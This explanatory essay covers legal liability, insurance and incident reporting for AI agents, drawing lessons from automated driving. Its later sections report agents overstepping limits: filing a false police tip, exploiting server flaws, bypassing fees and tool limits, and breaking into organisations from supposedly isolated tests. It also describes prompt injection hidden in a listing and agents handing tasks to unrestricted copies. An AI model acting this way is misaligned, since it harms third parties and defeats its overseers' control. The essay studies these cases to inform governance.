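A negligence claim does not depend on the contract, but American courts generally refuse to award damages in tort (the law of civil wrongs outside contract) for purely financial loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income near a leaking gas well, because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. The rule is meant to prevent unlimited claims and to leave commercial risks to contracts. It has exceptions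 for fraud and for some careless false statements, so a buyer misled by a *seller's* software may be able to recover damages. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal awarded a traveller about C$812 after Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed the airline's bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

### What Europe's new directive covers

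The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability directive. It covers products that first reach the EU market or go into use there after December 8, 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed that date from December 9 in May.

The Directive ends a long argument by treating software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. AI developers count as manufacturers and are liable for defects even if they were careful. Free and open-source software is exempt when nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

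EU product liability law does not treat information as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not liable under the old directive for telling readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A chatbot's maker could try to defend bad advice in the same way. The argument is weaker for an agent that places an order itself, because the new directive's preamble describes software as "capable of causing damage through its execution".

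The battery buyer's rights depend on what kind of loss the agent causes:

| What the agent does | Can she claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Spends €8,550 too much | No, the loss is purely financial |
| Buys a battery of the wrong voltage, which sets fire to her kitchen | Yes, if a defect in the agent led to the purchase |
| Deletes her family photos | Yes, unless she can restore them at no cost |
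| Deletes her client files | No, she uses them for work |
| Leaks her medical records | No, though data protection law may help |
| Destroys equipment belonging to a company | No, only people can claim |

Of the losses the Directive covers, lost data comes closest to being purely financial. The Swedish parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) even classes it as a purely financial loss.

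Where the Directive does apply, its terms favor claimants. People no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage themselves (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). National law may not cap a maker's liability, so countries must repeal limits like the €85 million cap that Pütz and colleagues described in Germany. Terms of service cannot reduce what the maker owes an injured person, either.

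If her kitchen burns, she can sue the company that sells the agent under its own name. If a defective AI model from another company caused the mistake, she can sue that company too, and either may have to pay her in full. An insurer that has already paid her can take over her claim.

Suppose the seller hid instructions in the listing that tricked the agent into choosing the wrong battery, an attack known as prompt injection. If the agent was defective because it was too easy to trick, the seller's dishonesty does not reduce what the maker owes. The user's own carelessness can reduce it, for example if she ignored an update that would have blocked the attack.

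### Updates and proof

Under the 1985 directive, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it had put the product on the market. The new directive removes that defence for software the maker still controls, and a maker has control for as long as it can send updates. The maker is therefore responsible for faulty updates and for behaviour the agent learned after sale. The preamble says that makers have no duty to issue updates, but a maker that can still send them is liable for harm caused by the lack of one needed to keep the product safe.

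Agents already on the market before December 9 stay under the old rules until someone substantially modifies them. Unless other safety rules set a test, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, and increases or changes the danger. Replacing an agent's underlying model might qualify. Makers have a reason to think about planned upgrades early, because an upgrade described in the first assessment is less likely to count as substantial.

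The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage. But once her claim looks plausible, the court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. In the burned kitchen example, that might be a record of the pages the agent read and the steps it took before ordering. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence in a form she can understand.

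The court must presume a defect if the maker withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Where the law required an activity log, a missing log counts as a breach of such a requirement. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

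The maker can rebut each of these presumptions. It can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the maker controlled the product. That would be difficult to prove for prompt injection, which security researchers have been describing since 2022.

Claimants' strongest objection concerns products still in testing, because a company is not liable if it proves that it neither marketed the product nor put it into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes recent incidents with AI agents that have brought harm caused during testing into the European debate.

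### Who has adopted it

Member states have until December 9 to write the Directive into national law, and many will be late. The law firm Reed Smith's late-summer survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress.

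Germany has since joined the first group. According to Januschewsky, its parliament passed the law on October 8 and the government published it on October 27. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) tells German consumers that the law covers apps, AI systems and lost data from December 9. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament in late October, but no government bill had followed by December 4. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill on November 19 that would take effect on January 1, 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline. The full chamber was due to vote on November 25.

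The delay affects victims because a person generally cannot enforce an EU directive against a private company until national law implements it. A Spanish court would have to interpret Spain's current law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows. If that isn't enough, the victim may be able to bring a claim against the state for the delay.

National laws may differ even once they are finished. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals make it easier for claimants to use the presumption for technically difficult cases, which may conflict with the Directive's ban on stricter national rules. Finland will also deny makers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and the Directive allows countries to do this.

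### The proposal that Brussels withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. It did not limit claims to the losses listed in the Product Liability Directive, so it might have helped someone in the battery buyer's position in a country such as France, where negligence law compensates financial loss.

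The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act mainly sets safety duties that regulators enforce, and it gives injured people no general right to damages. The Commission has not yet proposed a replacement.

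### Is an AI system a product in American law?

American courts have no such statute, and their opinions differ on whether software can be a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two readers of a mushroom guide had eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the guide was not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that a scoring tool used in bail decisions was not a product under New Jersey law.

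The most important ruling for AI companies is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), about a 14-year-old who killed himself after forming an attachment to a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let the product liability claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that distinction. The distinction should favour people harmed by agents, since leaving out a spending limit or confirmation step is a design choice. It would not help recover the €8,550, because the bar on claims for purely financial loss applies to product liability too.

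Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that other people share the blame. The law creates no new claim and mainly stops companies from making the argument that failed for Air Canada.

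### Bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would do much more by classifying AI systems as products and creating a federal right to sue developers over defective design and inadequate warnings. Companies that deploy somebody else's system would be liable mainly if they substantially modified or deliberately misused it. The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, so the battery buyer might have a claim if she lived in the United States. The bill would also limit developers' ability to disclaim liability in their terms.

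Senator Cynthia Lummis had proposed nearly the opposite a few months earlier. Her RISE Act would protect developers from some claims over errors made by AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, as long as the developers disclosed how the tools work and where they fail.

A later proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, concentrates on safety rules and state powers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). For three years, it would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use and deployment. AB 316 would probably survive because it governs what defendants may argue in court and applies to users as well as developers, though a developer would have some room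 to contest that.

Critics of the draft said it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a national maximum. Lawmakers proposed further AI safeguards over the summer and early fall, according to Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far*. None of these bills appears to have become law.

### What insurers exclude and what they will cover

A standard American business liability policy covers injuries, property damage and a few other wrongs, such as defamation in advertising. It could pay for the burned kitchen but would not cover the unwanted batteries. A company selling agents would need professional or technology liability insurance for that kind of loss.

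Some insurers are now removing AI from both kinds of policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage, while a narrower one excludes only wrongs such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for its professional and directors' policies, which would remove cover for claims connected with almost any use of AI. The exclusions are optional, so a business has to read its own policy to learn whether it is covered. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice for insurance brokers, warns that the new product liability law may leave gaps in businesses' existing policies.

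Other insurers sell cover for AI failures. Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for claims that arise when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure agents, combines cover with its own standard, AIUC-1. To be certified, a company has to let outsiders test whether its agent leaks data, invents facts, takes harmful actions or follows malicious instructions. They must repeat the tests at least every quarter because agents change so often. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced in February 2026 that it had obtained cover this way.

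An insurer that requires such tests can influence a design before anyone is hurt, as the British motor insurers hoped to. No public claims record yet shows whether certified agents cause fewer losses. The start-up profits when more companies seek its certificate, so it has a reason to keep the standard achievable.

### Which incidents companies must report

No regulator would hear about the 20 batteries. California's law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, and the EU's AI Act require reports only of much more serious events:

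| | California | EU, most capable general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Providers of systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| **What they report** | Deaths or injuries from stolen or altered models or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Serious harm to people, rights, property or the environment; disrupted infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | Much the same kinds of harm, without a separate category for cybersecurity |
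| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | 2 days for infrastructure or widespread violations, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | Duty in force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Postponed, mostly to December 2027 |

The EU deadlines for reporting incidents with general-purpose models come from a voluntary code of practice. The AI Act requires only that companies report "without undue delay", so a company that has not signed the code has more room to argue about timing. California counts harm as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It can fine the largest developers up to $1 million per violation. The public will see only anonymised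 summaries of the incident reports California receives, starting in 2027.

The European and Californian rules could treat the same incident differently. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026, and that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by agents. The European code's five-day reporting deadline covers a serious break-in by an agent even if nobody is hurt. In California, a developer would have to report a break-in that injured nobody and fell short of a catastrophe only if the model had also deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

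## Which lessons from driving apply to software agents

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described four kinds of incident involving its agents and real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed a token or a fee to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-page tool. Anthropic said the harm was minimal, so few of these incidents are likely to reach a court, but they are still useful for checking how far the safety features of automated cars apply to agents.

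### Permitted tools instead of permitted roads

For a software agent, the equivalent of an operational design domain (ODD) is the set of tools, websites and accounts it may use and the amount it may spend. The two are most alike in how their limits can be enforced. Software can block an agent from acting outside its limits, just as Mercedes' Drive Pilot would not operate outside its ODD. Written instructions are like the Autopilot manual, which drivers could ignore.

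In the best-known incident in the October report, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), its instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. One page had a police form for tips about an unsolved murder, and Claude filled it in with an invented sighting. The instructions listed what was forbidden, so they allowed anything their writer forgot, whereas an ODD lists where a car may drive and rules out everywhere else.

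Unlike an automated car at the edge of its map, a software agent that meets a barrier may look for another way in. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview responded when it could not reach a university's online tool. It found a script on the university's server that returned any file requested, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands through it. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". An agent that works around restrictions needs limits enforced by software it can't alter.

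Even isolated test environments can fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins at real organisations during security tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. The equivalent in driving would be to leave a test track's gate open onto a motorway when the car has been set to treat every pedestrian as a dummy.

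Software agents can also start other agents, which creates a problem that cars don't have. A spending limit does little if the agent can hand the purchase to a copy of itself that has no limit. Kolt (2025) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that a human agent can typically appoint a subagent only if the principal (the person the agent acts for) consents, or in an emergency when the two can't communicate.

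### Approval prompts and proof of attention

A takeover request hands over the whole driving task, while an approval prompt covers one action. Both shift responsibility to a person at a time set by the software, and that timing can be poor. An agent that asks for approval five seconds before a payment deadline gives its user little more chance to respond than George McGee had when Autopilot aborted just before his crash.

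An agent's maker has less of an excuse than a carmaker, because an agent can usually reach a minimal risk condition just by waiting. If nobody answers, the payment stays unsent. A car can't pause on a motorway while its driver thinks, so the UN rule makes it keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stop like the agent's for its tests. When a classifier detects a model trying to escape the test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Stopping isn't always harmless, since an agent that halts halfway through moving a company's database may leave it unusable. The prompt should therefore come before the first step that the user can't reverse.

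A click on an approval prompt shows only that someone was at the keyboard, just as torque on a steering wheel shows only that a hand was on it. To check whether the user is paying attention, as a cabin camera does with a driver, an agent might record how long the prompt was on screen and whether the user opened the invoice. The maker could also ask the user to type part of the account number, or occasionally insert a false prompt that a careful reader would reject.

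A driver who looks up can see a stopped truck, but a user who reads every word of an agent's prompt may still be unable to tell a supplier from a fraudster. As Kolt points out, people often hire an agent because they lack the skill to do the work, so they can't easily check it either. Frequent prompts probably make users check less carefully, because people stop paying attention to a system that is usually right, as Uber's operators did with a car that usually drove well.

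### Who pays when the user clicks yes?

Suppose a fraudster emails new bank details for a supplier, and a bookkeeping agent accepts them. When a €40,000 payment to the supplier is due, the agent shows the business owner the supplier's name and the amount, and asks for approval five seconds before the bank's cut-off. The owner clicks yes, and the money is lost because the transfer can't be reversed.

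In this invented market, one customer in 1,000 loses a payment this way each year, an expected loss of €40 per customer. The maker could keep the bare prompt. For €6 per customer per year, including the annoyance, it could warn the owner as soon as the bank details change, which would prevent half of the losses. For €15, it could hold every first payment to a new account for a day while it checks who owns the account, which would prevent 90% of them.

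| Yearly cost per customer | Bare prompt | Early warning | One-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | €0 | €6 | €15 |
| Remaining losses | €40 | €20 | €4 |
| **Total for everyone** | €40 | €26 | €19 |
| Maker's cost if the user bears the losses | €0 | €6 | €15 |
| Maker's cost if it bears a third of them | €13.33 | €12.67 | €16.33 |
| Maker's cost if it bears all of them | €40 | €26 | €19 |

A rule that makes users liable for losses caused by a software agent, as drivers are for losses caused by a car, rewards makers for showing bare approval prompts. It also encourages them to ask for approval constantly, because each click shifts a possible loss to the user.

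If the maker pays a third of the losses, the share the jury assigned to Tesla in *Benavides*, the early warning is the maker's cheapest option by less than a euro. The one-day hold is the best design overall, but the maker would choose it only if its share of the losses rose above about 56%. In practice, the share would depend on the design. If a maker could prove that the owner had a day to read a clear warning, its share might fall to a tenth and its cost to €8. Under fault-sharing, makers therefore benefit from proving that the user had a real chance to review the payment, but also from writing warnings mainly to look good in court.

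If the maker has to pay for losses, it has a reason to choose the hold over the warning. Users would have less reason to read warnings, a response similar to the one Di and colleagues modelled among human drivers. If carelessness meant that the warning prevented only a fifth of losses instead of half, its total cost would rise to €38, while the hold would still cost €19 because it doesn't depend on the user. Fraud is a bigger worry. Few people would step in front of a car for the compensation, but an owner could send €40,000 to a friend and blame the agent. The maker might respond by refusing large transfers altogether, much as Mercedes and BMW limited Level 3 to slow traffic.

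Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 offers a better model than any of these. After a handover, the person in the driver's seat keeps their immunity for an offence that careful driving could not have avoided. Under a similar rule for software agents, an owner who clicked to approve an action would bear the loss only if a careful person with the same information and time would have refused. The owner had five seconds and no sign that the account had changed, so the maker would pay. If she had dismissed a clear warning the day before, she would bear the loss.

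### A log that nobody reads

An agent's log can be better evidence of a defect than data from the recorder that the UN rule requires in cars, because the log can include every page the agent read and every step it took. But an agent's error is usually harder to notice than a crash, because a form with false information looks like any other until somebody checks it.

Claude sent the Philadelphia tip on July 18, 2026, and Anthropic discovered it on September 28. The police said they first learned of it when the company told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's report dates this notice to October 8. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, but the police still called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

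Even if a reporting order like NHTSA's had covered agents, its thresholds would have excluded the tip, because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. An order for agents would need to list types of conduct instead, such as unauthorised access or false statements to the police. Its thresholds should also be low, since low thresholds were useful at Avride.

If the tip had counted, the five-day deadline would have helped very little:

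| | What happened | Five days from discovery | Five days, plus a log review every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip sent | July 18 | July 18 | July 18 |
| Company finds it | September 28 | September 28 | August 17 at the latest |
| Police told, or report due | October 7 | October 3 | August 22 at the latest |
| Total delay | 81 days | 77 days | At most 35 days |

The clock in NHTSA's order starts when the company receives notice, and 72 of the 81 days had passed by then. Ford's late discovery of BlueCruise crashes shows the same weakness. A duty to search the logs would have saved far more time, if the search had worked. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from runs with internet access, so the company did not find a January break-in until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan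 flagged. Searching customers' logs would also raise privacy problems that searching a company's own test logs does not.

The 30-second look-back window would be irrelevant to the tip, since the agent submitted the form itself. Such a window matters when a person takes the last step. If an agent saves a fraudster's bank details in May and the owner pays the invoice by hand in June, the agent was "off" at the moment of loss. A window for payments would have to last weeks or cover every earlier step in the same task. Either version would also include many losses the agent did not cause.

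NHTSA's order doesn't require a carmaker to notify the victim of a crash, because someone hit by a car already knows. People affected by a software agent may not know, as the Philadelphia police did not, so a rule for agents should require the company to tell them.

Companies do not always disclose incidents voluntarily. Bot Mutiny reports that Google's Gemini guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* contacted it.

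### Safety cases without a route

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) resembles a safety case. In it, the company argues that its models of summer 2025 did not pose a significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, which fits UL 4600's requirement that developers keep revising a safety case after launch.

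The pilot report's claim is too broad, and concerns harms too grave, to cover a false tip or a lost €40,000. A safety case for the bookkeeping agent would make a narrower claim, for example that the agent never pays an account the customer has not knowingly confirmed. An obvious defeater, or reason the claim could be false, is that customers approve payments without reading them. The maker could track the share of approvals that arrive within two seconds as a safety performance indicator, and change the design if that share passed a set limit.

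Evidence of safety is harder to gather for software agents than for cars. Uber's trips in Tempe were far too few to prove safety, but they were on the route in question. A general-purpose agent gets unfamiliar tasks every day, and replacing its underlying model can make earlier tests obsolete. A language model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar, 2025) proposes safety documentation modelled on nuclear energy, aviation software and healthcare. This would help outsiders check a developer's claims, but it can't give them a fixed set of tasks to test.

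### No odometer, no compulsory insurer

Few incident rates for agents are available. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives one, from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In nine of 43 runs (21%), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The runs were hacking challenges with the usual safeguards off, so the rate doesn't show how often such actions occur in ordinary use.

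Miles are a crude but standard measure of driving, whereas a task might be answering one email or writing software for a week. A maker could therefore improve its agent's failure rate by splitting tasks into smaller ones, much as California's test fleets could choose which takeovers to report. Many tasks also lack a human baseline. Swiss Re compared Waymo with human drivers using insurance claims from billions of miles of human driving, but there is no similar record for filling in forms on thousands of random websites, because nobody does that as a job.

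A cyclist hit by a car can usually claim on compulsory insurance. The owner who lost €40,000 has no such insurance to claim on, and American courts rarely award damages for purely financial loss. Britain's rule that the insurer pays first would work for agents only if insurance for them were compulsory, and insurers have little claims history to help them price it.

Several firms may share responsibility for the lost payment, including the model's developer, the company that built the bookkeeping agent on it, and the bank. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) compares such firms to companies that jointly produce a product, each with a duty suited to its role. This is fair to the firms, but the victim has to spend money working out which one failed. British law makes one company answerable to the state for how each authorised car drives, and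 a similar rule would suit agents that move money.

Making the agent itself a legal person would not solve the problem, because the agent may have no human officeholder whom the law can find and replace. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that nonhuman legal persons, from corporations to Hindu idols, have always worked through such officeholders.

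### Reasonable care and loyal agents

Much of the law depends on intent. For software that has none, Ayres and Balkin propose holding the people and companies behind it to objective standards such as reasonable care. Nobody could lower their duty by using an AI in place of a person, and a warning would not excuse a careless design. Experience with automated driving supports the point about warnings, since Tesla's did not stop McGee from getting 23 strikeouts in three months.

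When a law can't drop its intent requirement, Ayres and Balkin would presume that the program intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional. These approaches could matter for a false police tip, which is usually a crime only if someone means to deceive. The driving cases didn't require attributing intent to software, because the *Benavides* jury judged Autopilot's design and Tesla's conduct.

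The AI policy group Fathom objects that judges and juries without technical training set any standard of reasonable care only after someone has been hurt. In *Benavides*, for example, a jury in 2025 had to decide what a reasonable carmaker would have built in 2019.

Kolt finds that the usual tools of the law governing human agents fit software badly, because bonuses and penalties don't motivate software and people can't keep up with work done at superhuman speed. Kolt wants agents to take account of interests beyond their users', be visible to outsiders and be covered by clear liability rules. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, object that Kolt offers no concrete technical means for achieving this. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) adds that proposals of this kind rely heavily on common law and leave out civil, religious and customary systems. Experience with driving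 best supports the proposal for visibility, because compulsory crash reports led to the Avride investigation.

Kolt also thinks that software agents often fail through incompetence, whereas human agents often fail through disloyalty. The October incidents fit neither description. For example, Claude Mythos 5 served its user competently at someone else's expense when it queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Riedl and Desai would make agents loyal except where loyalty breaks the law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues would also design agents to obey the law (*Law-Following AI*, 2025). Britain already requires an automated car to be able to travel legally, but traffic law is much narrower than the range of laws a software agent might break.

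### Harms too large to insure

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes strict liability for developers, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for near misses. Ordinary damages can't deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, so the punitive damages would make developers pay for that risk when a smaller failure reveals it.

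Weil imagines an agent that tricks and coerces people into joining a risky drug trial. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. If the jury finds that deploying the agent carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

That award is 200 times the compensation. In *Benavides* the punitive damages were less than five times Tesla's share of the compensation, and Tesla is still contesting them. Florida usually caps punitive damages for each claimant at three times the compensation or $500,000, whichever is greater, so it would allow only about $50 million of Weil's $2 billion. Weil accepts that courts resist high multiples and usually require malice or recklessness, and suggests that legislatures could change the rules.

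The method also depends on small failures happening before large ones. If only one such deployment in ten led to a lawsuit, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that a developer might eliminate the small failures without reducing the large risk much.

Weil was responding to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which treats tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. The driving record supports that view, because regulators prompted most of the documented changes. But it doesn't fully test Weil's plan, because none of the seven cases combined strict liability for the maker with compulsory insurance. Compulsory insurance would also give a cautious insurer influence over deployment, because a developer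 could not deploy its model unless it bought cover or raised enough capital to self-insure.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prefers negligence to strict liability because it gives more weight to a technology's benefits to others. Courts would extend negligence to financial loss when a model behaves much like a thief or fraudster. A victim could then reach a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. This avoids part of the problem of missing human baselines, but it would not obviously help the business owner, whose agent was fooled rather than dishonest.

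Ramakrishnan also warns that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, since whatever they find may become evidence against them. A company that searches 481 million transcripts takes a legal risk it could avoid by not looking. This is a good reason to require such searches, as NHTSA's questions in effect did at Avride.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models if they opt into certification by private bodies that the government oversees. Certification could bring in outside assessors before anyone is hurt, but *Benavides* is a strong argument against the protection. McGee misused Autopilot, and the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had made this easy. Such protection could have blocked their suit unless it excluded misuse that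 the maker could foresee and cheaply prevent.
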